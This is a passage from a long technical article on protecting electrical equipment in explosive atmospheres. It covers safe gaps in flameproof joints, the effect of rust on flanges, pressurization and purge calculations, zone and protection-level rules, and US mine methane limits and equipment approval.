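The maximum experimental safe gap (MESG), which helps to sort gases into groups, reduces all this to one number for each gas. Under a British definition from 1977, which Phillips quotes, a gap in the standard 25-millimetre joint has to prevent transmission in ten tests. His compilation includes these values, which PTB obtained with a 20-millilitre vessel:

| Gas | Gas group | MESG |
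|---|---|---|
| Methane | I (mines) | 1.14 mm |
| Propane | IIA | 0.92 mm |
| Ethylene | IIB | 0.65 mm |
| Acetylene | IIC | 0.37 mm |
| Hydrogen | IIC | 0.29 mm |

Propane is just above the 0.9-millimetre boundary between IIA and IIB, and many other gases are close to the boundary on either side. Phillips warns that experimental error could decide which group they go into. Some experts wanted to move the boundary to 0.8 millimetres, where there are few gases, but the IEC did not accept this.

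The size of the test vessel hardly affects the MESG of most gases, which is about the same in an eight-litre sphere as in the 20-millilitre vessel. Carbon disulphide is an exception. Its MESG is 0.34 millimetres in the small vessel but 0.20 in the large one. Phillips attributes this to its low flame speed, which makes the speed of the escaping gas depend more on the size of the vessel. If a designer applied the small vessel's figure to a large box, the gap could be 70% wider than is safe.

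Size also matters when an enclosure is tiny. In Padron Herrera's 0.09-cubic-centimetre cavity, a hydrogen explosion needed a gap wider than the table's 0.29 millimetres to escape, even though the joints were only 2 to 6 millimetres long. Little pressure builds up in such a small space, so the gas comes out slowly and the metal has time to cool it. PTB's volume reports a plan for the eighth edition of IEC's flameproof standard to allow any kind of joint in enclosures of up to 10 cubic centimetres, as long as the enclosures pass the non-transmission test. The seventh edition, from 2014, was still current and under review in 2025, according to a listing for the standard.

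The conditions outside the joint matter too. For many years American laboratories used the Westerberg apparatus, in which the outer chamber was smaller than the explosion chamber and had no vent. It gave diethyl ether an MESG of 0.30 millimetres, which would put it in Group IIC, compared with 0.87 in Europe, which would put it in IIB. Phillips explains that hot gas from the explosion warmed and pressurized the small outer chamber, which made the gas there easier to ignite. He considers this unrealistic, because the vapour around industrial equipment is normally free to expand. The same reasoning suggests caution about putting a flameproof box inside another small, closed cabinet.

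Acetylene is harder to predict. It usually behaves much like hydrogen, but some experimenters have seen it ignite the gas outside through gaps too small to measure. Phillips links the lowest results to acetylene decomposing on particles of carbon. The IEC standard permits flat flanges for acetylene only in enclosures of up to 500 cubic centimetres, with a joint at least 9.5 millimetres long and a gap of no more than 0.04 millimetres, about a ninth of the MESG in the table.

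Ignition near the MESG is partly a matter of chance, so the MESG is not a sharp limit for any gas. Bruce and Johnson (1948), in *A statistical method of assessing the safety of gaps between flanges*, analysed British tests and found that the chance of ignition outside rises roughly linearly as the gap widens. A run of tests without an ignition can therefore be misleading. British researchers usually required 20 tests in a row without an ignition, but a joint that fails one time in ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time. PTB's measurements used only three repeats at each gap, and the same joint would pass all three about 73% of the time.

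Permitted gaps in real equipment therefore have to be well below the MESG. British researchers once estimated that the odds against an ignition outside would be a million to one at a gap of about three-quarters of the MESG, though the fraction varied a lot between gases. Three-quarters of the MESG for propane is about 0.7 millimetres.

### What rust and grooves do to a joint

The permitted gap can be narrower still. *An Experimental Study of the Influence of Major Damage of Flame Gap Surfaces*, a University of Bergen thesis, gives a permitted gap of 0.4 millimetres for the propane joint it examines, compared with a true limit of 0.92 millimetres. The joint could open to more than twice its permitted width before the explosion was likely to get through in the test.

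The Bergen researchers wanted to know whether such a joint also needs smooth faces. The IEC standard limits the faces' average roughness to 6.3 micrometres and requires owners to restore damaged faces to their original condition, but it doesn't define how much damage matters. Even light rust can therefore lead to an expensive overhaul.

The propane experiments used one apparatus with a circular flange and another with a rectangular slit. Both contained air with 4.2% propane, and the spark was 14 millimetres from the gap, the distance at which the explosion got through most easily. The researchers damaged the faces and then measured the MESG again. A lower MESG meant that the damage had made the joint less safe.

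In *MESG for Propane/Air in Standard Circular-Flange Experiments*, Opsvik, Grov and Eckhoff found that neither sandblasting nor rust on carbon-steel flanges significantly affected the maximum experimental safe gap (MESG). Eckhoff, Arntzen and colleagues (2012), also working with propane, reported in *Is the safe performance of flame gaps in flameproof electrical apparatus deteriorated* that flange faces could suffer considerable damage without performing any worse, and that some mechanical damage improved their performance.

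The results might have been worse for gases with smaller safe gaps, so the group went on to test ethylene and hydrogen. For ethylene, *An Experimental Investigation of the Effect of Rust and Mechanical damage* (2012) compared slits before and after rusting, and found that the gas outside ignited less often after rusting. No rusted slit let the first explosion through. The first explosion matters because a box in a plant should be inspected after it, before another can occur. The study also tested grooves milled across the faces, at right angles to the gas flow. The shallowest grooves left the maximum experimental safe gap (MESG) unchanged, and the deepest increased it.

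For the hydrogen tests, Ringdal left six slits beside the sea for one month and another six for two months. Rust increased the safe gap, and more rust increased it further. Grooves across the flow also increased it, and gas leaving a grooved joint was cooler than gas leaving an undamaged one. Ringdal concludes that the 6.3-micrometre limit is arbitrary. The group's published paper on both gases, *Is the safe performance of flame gaps in flameproof electrical apparatus deteriorated* (Arntzen, Ringdal and colleagues, 2014), says more cautiously that considerable damage need not reduce performance.

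The cooler gas fits Phillips's account. Grooves across the flow probably disturb the gas and bring more of it into contact with the metal, so the jet starts cooler. Rust is also rough, and it takes up more room than the steel it replaces, which may leave less space for the gas. The experiments are good evidence that rough faces alone are not a reason to scrap a joint. They come from a single research group, but they cover all three gas groups used outside mines, and their results are consistent.

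The experiments do not show that a neglected box is safe, because they changed the surface of the joint while the apparatus controlled the gap. A bent flange changes the gap itself, and for the propane joint an extra 0.52 millimetres would use up the whole margin. A hydrogen joint can tolerate much less, since its MESG is only 0.29 millimetres. A groove that runs from the inside of the box to the outside is also worse than one that runs across the flow, because it gives the gas a deeper channel all the way out.

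These experiments also cannot settle whether missing bolts are dangerous. If a fitter leaves out one of the 16 bolts on the switch's cover, the average load on the other 15 rises only from 6 to 6.4 kN, and they may well hold. But the empty hole doubles the distance between the bolts on either side of it, and an evenly loaded beam bends about 16 times as far when the distance between its supports doubles. A cover isn't quite a beam, but it could bend in a similar way, opening the joint dangerously at that point without any bolt breaking. Heavy corrosion could also weaken the bolts or the walls, even if the same rust on the flanges did no harm.

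### Explosions that are not gas explosions

The certificate for a flameproof box covers an explosion of the gas that has entered it. The explosion ends when the fuel or the oxygen runs out, so the amount of gas in the box limits the energy released. If the switch's box is 0.2 metres deep, it holds 24 litres, and a mixture with 4% propane would release about 80 kilojoules.

A short circuit inside the box can release much more energy than the gas explosion. The switch's ordinary arc lasts only a moment, which is enough to ignite the gas, but an arc between the supply conductors can continue until a fuse or circuit breaker cuts the power. An arc carrying 10,000 amperes at 200 volts has a power of 2 megawatts. In 40 milliseconds, or two cycles of a 50-hertz supply, it would release as much energy as the gas explosion. If the breaker took a fifth of a second to open, the total would be 400 kilojoules,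 five times as much. Part of that energy would go into the metal instead of the gas, but the arc can melt through a wall or throw molten particles out through the joint.

Neither the water test nor the test explosion reproduces these effects. A box can pass both and still burst or burn through in a severe short circuit, so its safety also depends on the fuses and breakers upstream.

Lithium-ion batteries raise a similar difficulty. A failing cell can go into thermal runaway, in which its own reactions heat it faster than it can cool. It then gives off heat and gas even if no vapour has entered the box. In the LIdEX project, PTB studied the load this puts on flameproof enclosures.

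## Pressurization and purging: keeping the gas out

The pump motor's casing has gaps around the shaft and covers. HSE's *High voltage electric motors for use in hazardous atmospheres* (2010) says there is no practical way to seal such a casing. Pressurization doesn't need a seal, because a fan in a gas-free area supplies clean air through a duct and the air flows outwards through every gap.

The extra pressure inside can be very low. For a motor like this one, a test form from IECEx, the IEC's certification scheme for equipment in explosive atmospheres, requires at least 50 pascals, about a two-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. That pressure exerts a force of 6 newtons on a 0.4 by 0.3 metre cover, compared with 96,000 newtons for an explosion in the switch's flameproof box. But 50 pascals can drive air out through a gap at up to about 9 metres per second, much faster than vapour can drift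 in.

### From the first flush to the last hot part

Before the motor can start, the fan has to flush out any vapour that got into the casing while the fan was off. The IECEx form, written for the 2001 edition of the IEC's pressurization standard, gives the sequence for the strictest type. A controller monitors the pressure in the casing and the flow at its outlet. When both are high enough, it starts a timer, and when the timer runs out, it allows the power to be switched on. If any step fails, the sequence restarts. The flow sensor is at the outlet because air that escapes through a gap near the inlet does nothing to clear the far end.

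Once the motor is running, the fan may only need to replace the air that leaks out, as long as the pressure holds. HSE gives a normal pressure of about 6 millimetres of water, or 60 pascals. If the pressure fails, the controller raises an alarm or cuts the power.

The air has to keep flowing for a while after the motor stops. Suppose the casing holds 500 litres of air at 80 °C when the fan stops. As that air cools to 20 °C, it shrinks by 17%, and the casing draws in about 85 litres from the pump room. Any vapour in those 85 litres could touch metal that is still hotter than the motor's temperature class allows.

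Opening a door also releases the pressure. In the strictest type, a door that opens without a tool must have an interlock that cuts the power. If parts inside need time to cool, the casing must open only with a tool or key, and a label gives the waiting time.

### Why purging alone protects only the start

Some motors use purging without pressurization. HSE describes large high-voltage motors of the increased-safety and non-sparking types whose rotors may spark as they start. The sparks occur when strong forces move the rotor's metal bars and interrupt stray currents. A purge before each start removes any gas that those sparks could ignite. After the start, the purge flow stops and nothing monitors the air in the casing.

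This is not enough, because the motor can also spark after it has started. HSE warns that small discharges can occur on the surface of the stator windings, the fixed coils around the rotor, while the motor is running. These could ignite gas that entered an hour after the start. In motors that circulate the same air through a heat exchanger, the gas would also stay inside for a long time.

Pressurization without purging has the opposite weakness, because vapour already in the casing would still be there at the start. The small flow that replaces leakage would clear it only slowly. At 10 litres a minute, that flow would take more than four hours to pass five casing volumes through a 500-litre casing.

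### How much air a purge needs

Suppose that the clean air mixes instantly with everything in the casing. Call the casing's volume *V*, the flow of air *Q* and the concentration of gas *C*. In a short time d*t*, the air that leaves carries away a volume of gas equal to *QC* d*t*, so:

*V* d*C* = −*QC* d*t*

If the concentration at the start is *C*₀, the solution is:

*C*/*C*₀ = exp(−*Qt*/*V*) = exp(−*N*)

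Here *N* is the number of casing volumes of air that have passed through. The table applies the formula to a casing that starts full of pure methane. Methane is explosive at concentrations between 4.4% and 17% in air.

| Volumes of air | Methane left | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Too rich to burn |
| 2 | 13.5% | Explosive |
| 3 | 5.0% | Explosive |
| 4 | 1.8% | Too lean to burn |
| 5 | 0.7% | Too lean to burn |

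Under the 2001 edition, manufacturers can specify a purge of five volumes without testing it. That dilutes pure methane to less than a sixth of its lower explosive limit. The margin is smaller for propane, whose limit is 1.7%, but a casing is unlikely to start full of gas.

A very rich mixture passes through the explosive range as it is purged. If the fan supplies 250 litres a minute to the 500-litre casing, five volumes take ten minutes. A casing that started full of pure methane would hold an explosive mixture from about three and a half minutes to just over six. If the fan stopped after four minutes but the timer kept counting, the motor could start in an explosive mixture, so the controller has to restart the purge after an interruption.

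The formula underestimates how much gas remains in dead corners. Suppose that the casing also has a 10-litre terminal compartment, which exchanges only half a litre of gas a minute with the main space. After the ten-minute purge, the main space and the outlet would be at about 0.8% methane, but the compartment would still be at about 67%. That mixture is too rich to burn, but it would become flammable as it mixed with more air.

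Purging with more air is a poor way to clear the terminal compartment. The American standard, from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), requires ten volumes of air for motors of two of its three types, according to *Standards Update Notice* (2026), a summary of recent changes by the certification company Intertek. In a well-mixed casing, ten volumes would leave less than 0.01% of the original gas, but the terminal compartment would still have about 41%. The compartment needs better vents or its own air supply, and IECEx's form requires one or the other for internal compartments. The exceptions are sealed devices and components with less than 20 cubic centimetres of free space, as long as these add up to less than 1% of the enclosure's free volume.

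Gas can also collect because of its density. Propane is about one and a half times as heavy as air, so it can lie at the bottom of an enclosure while clean air passes over it from an inlet to an outlet near the top. Laboratories check for this by filling the enclosure with at least 70% test gas, purging it and measuring what remains at chosen points. To cover all flammable gases, they use helium for the light ones and argon or carbon dioxide for the heavy ones. The purge must reduce helium to below 1%, and argon or carbon dioxide to below 0.25%.

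With perfect mixing, reducing argon from 70% to 0.25% takes 5.6 volumes of air, so a casing could satisfy the five-volume rule and still fail this test. If the clean air instead pushed the gas ahead of it without mixing, one volume would be enough. The five-volume rule is a convenient convention, and a test is better evidence for a casing with a complicated interior.

### The types px, py and pz, and X, Y and Z

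The IEC has three types of pressurization, and NFPA has three similar ones. The types differ in how often gas is present outside the casing and in what the casing contains. American plants may use Divisions instead of zones. Division 1 covers Zones 0 and 1, and Division 2 corresponds to Zone 2. NFPA's *Standard for Purged and Pressurized Enclosures for Electrical Equipment* (2024) allows Type X and Type Z casings to contain equipment that can ignite gas, but allows Type Y casings to contain only equipment suitable for Division 2 or Zone 2.

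| IEC and NFPA types | Place | What may be inside | Minimum pressure (IEC, 2001) | Response to lost pressure (NFPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| px and X | Zone 1 | Parts that spark or run hot in normal use | 50 Pa | Automatic power cut |
| py and Y | Zone 1 | Only equipment that would be acceptable in Zone 2 | 50 Pa | Alarm |
| pz and Z | Zone 2 | Parts that spark or run hot in normal use | 25 Pa | Alarm or, in some cases, an indicator |

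NFPA's ten-volume rule for motors applies to Types Y and Z and requires a pressure of at least 25 pascals during the purge.

Type px needs the most equipment because its contents could ignite gas at any moment and gas is fairly likely to be present outside the enclosure. It requires a timer, a pressure sensor and a flow sensor to verify the purge. For py and pz, a label giving the purge flow and time can be enough, and the operator is responsible for following it. The contents of a py enclosure do not normally spark, so they could ignite gas only if they developed a fault and the enclosure also lost pressure. A pz enclosure may contain sparking parts, but gas is rarely present outside it. Equipment that does not normally spark or run hot needs no pressurization in Zone 2 unless it contains a source of gas.

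Both standards are changing. The IEC's current edition is the sixth, from 2014. Voting on a draft of the seventh closed in March 2026, and one listing gives July 2027 as the expected publication date. The types in the draft are pxb, pyb and pzc, where the last letter indicates the equipment protection level, Gb or Gc. NFPA's current edition is the 2027 edition of its *Standard for Purged and Pressurized Enclosures for Electrical Equipment* (2026). Intertek gives manufacturers until June 2027 to meet the 2024 edition, so products on sale may follow different editions for some time.

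### What happens when the pressure fails

If the fan stops, the motor's casing no longer keeps vapour out. HSE's guidance follows the 2008 edition of the European installation standard, which has since been updated. For a motor with no internal source of gas, the guidance requires an alarm in Zone 2 and an automatic power cut, or trip, in Zone 1. After an alarm, the user must restore the pressure as soon as possible, and within 24 hours at most, and take steps to keep flammable material out of the casing until then.

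The usual figures for each zone suggest why the rules differ. If vapour appears at random for an hour at a time, the chance of it appearing during a 24-hour repair is about 3% in a Zone 2 area with ten such hours a year, and over 90% in a Zone 1 area with 1,000. The vapour would still have to get into the casing, but relying on the casing to keep it out would be a poor substitute for cutting the power.

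A sudden loss of power is sometimes more dangerous than keeping the equipment running. If the pump circulates coolant through a chemical reactor, stopping it could let the reactor overheat. HSE allows other precautions in such cases, such as a second air supply. NFPA's 2021 edition lets the power stay on briefly, provided that lights and sounds raise the alarm where someone is always present.

Equipment that is already safe in the surrounding zone, such as a certified temperature sensor inside the motor, can stay on. The pressurization system's own devices must keep working when vapour may be present, so they need another type of protection unless they are outside the hazardous area. For example, a pressurized motor may depend on both of the other methods, with an intrinsically safe pressure sensor and a flameproof box for the switch that disconnects the motor.

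### Gas released inside the casing

Pressurizing a casing protects only against gas that comes from outside. When a motor drives a gas compressor, the two machines may share lubricating oil. Gas can dissolve in the oil at the compressor and come out again inside the motor, where the pressure sensor would not detect it. HSE links this route to explosions in high-voltage motors of other types.

If gas enters at a rate *g* and mixes well with an air flow *Q*, its concentration settles at *g*/(*Q* + *g*). With half a litre of methane and 10 litres of air a minute, the concentration would reach 4.8%, just above the lower explosive limit. Keeping it to a quarter of that limit would take about 45 litres of air a minute. HSE warns that the air flow in a pressurized motor may be too low to dilute gas released this way, and that manufacturers do not usually have their motors certified for such a release.

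HSE recommends against sharing oil between a motor and a compressor. In motors with bearings on separate pedestals, gas can escape from the oil into the room before it reaches the casing, but HSE says this effect is hard to quantify.

Some equipment, such as an analyser that takes samples from a pipe, has to have gas inside it. IECEx's form treats the internal pipework as infallible if it is metal, ceramic or glass with no moving joints, and its connections are welded, brazed or made by an equally permanent method. Otherwise the designer has to work out the largest possible leak and supply either enough air to dilute it to 25% of the lower explosive limit or enough inert gas, such as nitrogen, to keep oxygen to no more than 2%. The form permits only inert gas for liquid leaks and only air for gases with an upper explosive limit above 80%, presumably because such gases need so little oxygen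 to burn.

Dilution cannot protect the space right beside the leak, where the gas has not yet mixed with the air. Parts that could ignite the gas must be outside that space. If the equipment releases gas in normal operation, any electrical parts inside the space must be intrinsically safe at level "ia".

### Bad air and bypassed interlocks

The air supply can bring in vapour. If somebody parks a leaking solvent tank beside the fan's intake, the fan will fill the casing with contaminated air while the pressure and flow look normal. HSE therefore specifies air from a non-hazardous area, and NFPA (2021) has a similar rule for pressurized control rooms. Vapour can also enter through a hole where the duct crosses the pump room if the fan is at the motor's end, because the fan then sucks air along the duct. A fan at the other end would push clean air out through the hole.

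Compressed air brings a different risk, because if the regulator that reduces its pressure fails, the casing may receive far more pressure than it can withstand. IECEx's form includes a test with the regulator bypassed and a supply at 690 kilopascals or more. If 690 kilopascals reached the 0.4-by-0.3-metre cover, the force would be about 83,000 newtons, not far below that of an explosion in a flameproof box. A relief valve or vent has to prevent the pressure in the casing from rising that high.

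A technician who needs to work on the motor's circuits with the cover off may bypass the interlock after checking that no gas is present. If the technician forgets to restore it, the motor will run as usual but keep running if the air fails. Since 2021, NFPA has required any bypass to have an alarm and to need a tool, password or similar means to operate. The IEC's draft also adds a section on bypasses.

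### What makes pressurization fail-safe

Engineers call a system fail-safe if its failure leads to a safe state. In a px enclosure, the power shuts off if the air supply fails. Designers can also protect against some faults in the controls by using a relay that keeps the motor on only while it receives a signal from the pressure sensor. If the sensor's wire breaks, the relay opens and the motor stops.

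Disconnecting the motor when pressure is lost works only if the sensor detects the loss, the logic responds and the switch opens. The sensor could stick at its normal reading, or the switch's contacts could weld together. IECEx's form requires the controls of px and py enclosures to remain safe with a single fault, but those of pz enclosures are assessed only in normal operation. The IEC's draft refers to expected malfunctions instead of a "single fault", specifies which functions of a pxb enclosure they apply to, and introduces type tests for control systems.

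The sensor's position also matters, because a sensor in the supply pipe could show good pressure while a closed valve kept air from the motor. IECEx and Intertek both describe rules for px and Type X enclosures that require the sensor to take its reading from the enclosure itself, with no valve in between.

The fan also needs a power supply that the trip does not cut. Otherwise the motor would lose its air supply just as it began to cool, and the fan could not purge it before a restart. NFPA requires the fan's supply to branch off before the device that cuts the enclosure's power, or to come from a separate source.

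Unlike a flameproof box, a pressurized motor relies on a sensor that can stick, and it can run for years with a broken trip if its air supply never fails. Suppose a sensor sticks once in 50 years on average and gives no sign of it. With yearly tests, it would be out of action about 1% of the time. Without tests, there would be about a one-in-three chance that it had stuck within 20 years. HSE advises users to test the sensors routinely and check that the alarms and trips are correctly installed.

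Manufacturers have been able to leave some safety devices for the buyer to fit if they marked the equipment with an "X" and explained what it needed. The IEC's draft removes this option and requires users to verify the safety devices before putting the equipment into service.

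## Where each method is allowed

The solvent tank beside the pump room always contains vapour. No flameproof switch or pressurized motor may go inside, however well made. The pressure sensor may go inside if it and its barrier meet the strictest level of intrinsic safety.

The table gives the zones where each method is allowed. The last letter of a symbol usually shows the equipment protection level: "a" for Ga, "b" for Gb and "c" for Gc. The table also includes encapsulation, in which resin encloses the parts that could ignite gas so that gas cannot reach them.

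| Method | Symbol | Protection level | Zones | Current IEC 60079 part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic safety | ia | Ga | 0, 1, 2 | Part 11 (2023) |
| | ib | Gb | 1, 2 | |
| | ic | Gc | 2 | |
| Flameproof enclosure | da | Ga | 0, 1, 2, but only for the sensors of portable gas detectors | Part 1 (2014) |
| | db | Gb | 1, 2 | |
| | dc | Gc | 2 | |
| Pressurized enclosure | pxb, pyb (px, py) | Gb | 1, 2 | Part 2 (2014) |
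| | pzc (pz) | Gc | 2 | |
| Increased safety | eb | Gb | 1, 2 | Part 7 (2015) |
| | ec | Gc | 2 | |
| Encapsulation | ma | Ga | 0, 1, 2 | Part 18 (2025) |
| | mb | Gb | 1, 2 | |
| | mc | Gc | 2 | |

These permissions have been stable. SGS's *IEC 60079-0:2026* (2026) lists the significant changes in the new edition of the general requirements, and none of them moves a method to a different zone. *IEC 60079 Updates You Should Act On in 2026* (Lenk, 2026) reported that new editions of the flameproof and pressurization parts were still in committee.

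The law can lag behind the standards. According to Lenk, as of March 2026 the European Union had not yet formally cited the 2023 edition of the intrinsic safety standard, so manufacturers who wanted their products to be legally presumed compliant still had to use the European version from 2012.

### Why "ia" dominates Zone 0

In 2014 the IEC named three types of protection ("ia", "ma" and "da") that reach level Ga on their own. Only "ia" is in wide use in Zone 0. One reason may be that the cable feeding a device also has to cross Zone 0. In an intrinsically safe loop, the energy limit covers the cable too. Resin can keep gas away from an encapsulated device, but the device's cable may carry enough energy to ignite the gas if it breaks. The IEC required the cable to be as well protected as the device, for instance by a flameproof conduit or by equipment that detects current leaking to earth.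 Detailed installation rules for such cables were still under consideration.

The flameproof level "da" applies only to the catalytic sensor of a portable gas detector. The sensor works by burning gas on a heated element, so resin or clean air would keep the gas out, and limiting the electrical energy would not control the heat of the burning gas. A tiny flameproof housing lets gas in and stops flame from getting out.

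The IEC linked "da" to these sensors in its 2014 list of changes to the flameproof standard, and the US mine regulator says the level applies only to them. Summary tables can mislead on this point. Beckhoff's *Ignition protection types for electrical equipment in hazardous areas* lists "da" for Zone 0 without mentioning the restriction, so a reader might think a flameproof motor could go there. HSA leaves "da" out of its list.

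### More gas, more faults

The European Union's *Directive 2014/34/EU* (2014) divides equipment for places other than mines into three categories, which correspond to Zones 0, 1 and 2. Category 1 equipment must either have a second, independent means of protection that takes over if one fails, or stay safe when two independent faults occur. Category 2 equipment must stay safe despite frequent disturbances and the faults that designers normally have to consider. Category 3 equipment must be safe in normal operation.

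The directive's predecessor had the same requirements, which *The EC 'SAFEC' Project* (Wilday, Wray and Brown, 2003) summarised as a fault tolerance of at least two for category 1, at least one for category 2 and none for category 3. The summary is convenient, but the directive doesn't give a number for category 2.

Counting faults works better for a circuit, where an assessor can short one component and then another, than for a flameproof box. The box tolerates any number of sparks inside it, but a single badly bent flange could let an explosion out. In Zone 0, the box would fill with explosive mixture and the switch inside would ignite it repeatedly, and only one joint would protect the gas outside. Ordinary flameproof equipment is therefore allowed in Zones 1 and 2 but not in Zone 0.

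Wilday and colleagues also worked out how reliable the protection would need to be if the equipment inside could ignite gas at any moment. They assumed 20 deaths for every 100 explosions. If the acceptable risk of death is 1 in 100,000 a year, the acceptable frequency of explosions is:

10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 20,000 years

If gas is present for only a fraction *p* of the time, the protection may fail 1/*p* times as often:

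| Zone | Assumed chance that gas is present | Protection may fail at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20,000 years |
| 1 | 10% | 2,000 years |
| 2 | 0.1% | 20 years |

The chances of gas are unofficial worst cases for each zone, but the calculation still shows why an extra layer of protection helps so much. If an independent safeguard is out of action 1% of the time, adding it makes a dangerous failure 100 times rarer. That is enough to offset the higher chance of gas when moving from Zone 2 to Zone 1, and more than enough when moving from Zone 1 to Zone 0.

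The researchers then estimated the reliability of existing devices on a four-level scale, where each level means about ten times fewer failures than the one below. They proposed level 3 as the target for Zone 0, level 2 for Zone 1 and level 1 for Zone 2. A diode barrier reached level 4. The function that turns off a pressurized enclosure when its air fails reached level 2 or 3, depending on the air supply, and the purge function reached level 2. These results are consistent with the permission table, but they count only random hardware failures and exclude human errors such as installing the wrong barrier.

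### Combining two methods for Zone 0

A designer who cannot reach level Ga with one method may combine two methods that each reach Gb. The IEC sets out the conditions in Part 26 of its standard, last revised in 2021. The methods must rely on different physical principles, and a single failure must not defeat both. Assessors examine each method assuming the other has failed in the worst way.

One of the IEC's examples is a proximity switch, which detects nearby metal with a coil. The circuit is intrinsically safe at level "ib", and resin encloses it at level "mb". If the resin cracks and lets gas in, the circuit is still too weak to ignite it. If the circuit develops more faults than "ib" allows for, the resin still keeps the gas away. The assessor has to check that the resin can withstand the heat from a faulty circuit, because otherwise a circuit failure could make the resin fail too.

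The IEC rejects putting a flameproof box inside an increased safety box when the inner box contains parts that arc. An increased safety box is safe only if nothing inside it can ignite gas. If flame escaped from the inner box, it could ignite gas in the outer one, which could not contain the explosion. The IEC also rejects combining a flameproof box with powder filling, because both work by stopping a flame from spreading.

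The benefit of a second method depends heavily on this independence. If each method is out of action 1% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both are out together 0.01% of the time. If instead 5% of failures have a shared cause, as Wilday and colleagues assumed for a pressure sensor and a flow sensor in the same purge system, both are out together about 0.06% of the time, six times as often.

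When two combined methods both depend on an enclosure, the designer can put one complete enclosure inside another, each meeting the rules for its own method. If there is only one enclosure, it has to pass the impact test for mining equipment.

Part 26 also covers equipment that spans two zones, such as an instrument mounted through the wall of a tank. The section inside the tank needs level Ga and the section outside may need only Gb, as long as a suitable partition separates them. The manufacturer must state the partition's thickness in the instructions. If the partition will vibrate constantly and isn't made of corrosion-resistant metal, glass or ceramic, it needs extra endurance tests.

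### Mines cut the power when methane rises

Zones are based on a forecast of how often gas will be present. In a coal mine, methane seeps out of the coal as miners cut it, and ventilation has to keep diluting it. Mine rules therefore also set a limit based on measured methane levels.

The US rule for underground coal mines is *Actions for excessive methane*, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. When methane reaches 1.0% where miners are working or in the fresh air coming in, "electrically powered equipment in the affected area shall be deenergized", except for "intrinsically safe atmospheric monitoring systems". The mine must adjust its ventilation at once, and no other work may continue in that area until methane falls below 1.0%. At 1.5%, almost everyone must leave the area, and the mine must disconnect the equipment at the power source, with the same exception.

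Air that has already passed the working area carries more methane, so the rule for it is looser. At 1.0% methane the mine has to improve the ventilation, but the power can stay on until 1.5%.

Methane becomes explosive at 4.4%, so the power goes off at less than a quarter of that concentration. The margin also allows for imperfect measurement. Tests must be taken at least 12 inches from the roof, walls and floor, so they could miss a thin layer of methane against the roof. The exception keeps the monitors running when the crew most needs their readings. If a roof fall cuts a monitor's cable, any spark should be too weak to ignite the gas.

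Other US mines have similar rules. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025) reproduces one that requires mines to cut power at 1.0% methane, except to monitoring equipment that the regulator has found intrinsically safe. J. J. Keller's *Actions at 0.5 percent methane* (2025) gives the same exception at 0.5% for several other categories of mine.

The European directive classifies mining equipment by whether it must keep working in gas. M1 equipment (protection level Ma) must keep working, and it meets the same test as category 1. M2 equipment (protection level Mb) is switched off by the mine, but it must still withstand rough handling and changing conditions. The directive does not specify the methane concentration at which to switch it off. Unlike the US exceptions, the directive also does not limit the equipment that stays on in gas to intrinsically safe designs.

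### What the US mine regulator accepts

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must approve electrical equipment before anyone uses it in a gassy US mine. Its long-standing requirements, known as Part 18, allow two methods of protection, intrinsic safety and an explosion-proof or flameproof enclosure. Since January 2025, MSHA's *Testing, Evaluation, and Approval of Electric Motor-Driven Mine Equipment and Accessories* (2024) has let manufacturers use American versions of the IEC standards instead, but only at the highest levels of protection, "ia", "ma" and "da".

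This alternative does little for flameproof machinery. Level "da" covers only gas-detector sensors, so a flameproof motor still has to meet Part 18. The mining equipment manufacturer Komatsu asked MSHA to accept "db" too. It argued that MSHA's existing flameproof equipment would not qualify for Zone 0 either. It also argued that the equipment would not run in gas for long, because another US rule requires it to shut down automatically at 2.0% methane. Matrix, another manufacturer, said coal mines are more like Zone 1 or sometimes Zone 2.

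MSHA refused. It cited a 2006 comparison, which found that "db" enclosures needed changes to match MSHA's own, including limits on their length and surface temperature. NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, suggested accepting middle levels of protection together with ventilation monitoring and an automatic power cut. MSHA replied that this would require changing other regulations, which was outside the scope of the rule.

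The manufacturers seem right that a machine is not working in Zone 0 if it shuts down at 2.0% methane. But this doesn't answer MSHA's point about the enclosures, because an enclosure is dangerous in any zone if it gets too hot or if an explosion inside it is too strong.

MSHA had also proposed to accept the IEC's own texts, but dropped the idea after the standards body UL objected. UL said the IEC versions allowed less robust wiring and let manufacturers declare their own compliance with some requirements. It also objected that factories were audited only every 18 months. MSHA agreed, and noted that the US certification programme requires at least four factory visits a year. The National Mining Association, however, pointed out that Australia, New Zealand, Canada and South Africa allow miners to use devices assessed to IEC standards. The equipment maker Dräger said it knew of no incident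 caused by a gap in those standards.

### Classes and Divisions

Many US plants use an older system of Classes and Divisions instead of zones, although the US electrical code allows both. Class I covers gases and vapours, Class II covers dusts, and Class III covers fibres. Division 1 covers both Zone 0 and Zone 1, so a Division 1 label alone doesn't show that equipment is suitable for the inside of a tank. The gas groups are lettered in the opposite order to the IEC's: Group A is acetylene, B is hydrogen, C is ethylene and D is propane. Acetylene has its own group, whereas the IEC puts it with hydrogen in IIC.

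### Power often settles the choice

The permission table lists "ia" as acceptable in every zone, but it isn't always the best choice because it can't power large equipment. The 28-volt barrier supplies at most 0.65 watts, while manufacturers build flameproof motors of several megawatts. A 3-megawatt motor needs about 4.6 million times the barrier's maximum.

R. Stahl's *Marking of Electrical Equipment* lists main uses that reflect this. For example, intrinsic safety is used for sensors, flameproof enclosures for switchgear and motors, and pressurization for control cabinets and large motors. Increased safety is used for terminals, lights and motors whose rotors have no sliding contacts.

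Equipment that needs a lot of power is harder to protect in Zone 0, so designers usually put the motor somewhere else. A stirrer in a solvent tank can have its motor outside, in Zone 1, with a shaft through the wall. Part 26 allows a partition with a close-fitting joint around the shaft and natural ventilation to disperse any gas that gets through. The shaft could still rub and heat up, so the designer also has to assess mechanical sources of ignition.

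### A tank, a pump and an analyser

Suppose the plant's solvent is toluene. At 20 °C, toluene has a vapour pressure of about 2.9 kilopascals, so air left above the liquid for long enough contains about 2.9% vapour. Toluene vapour is explosive in air at concentrations between roughly 1.1% and 7.1%. The space above the liquid is therefore explosive most of the time, which makes it Zone 0.

Wilday and colleagues, however, treated the inside of a tank of liquefied petroleum gas as equivalent to Zone 2, because the gas is usually too rich to burn. That would no longer hold if air got in, for example when workers emptied the tank for maintenance.

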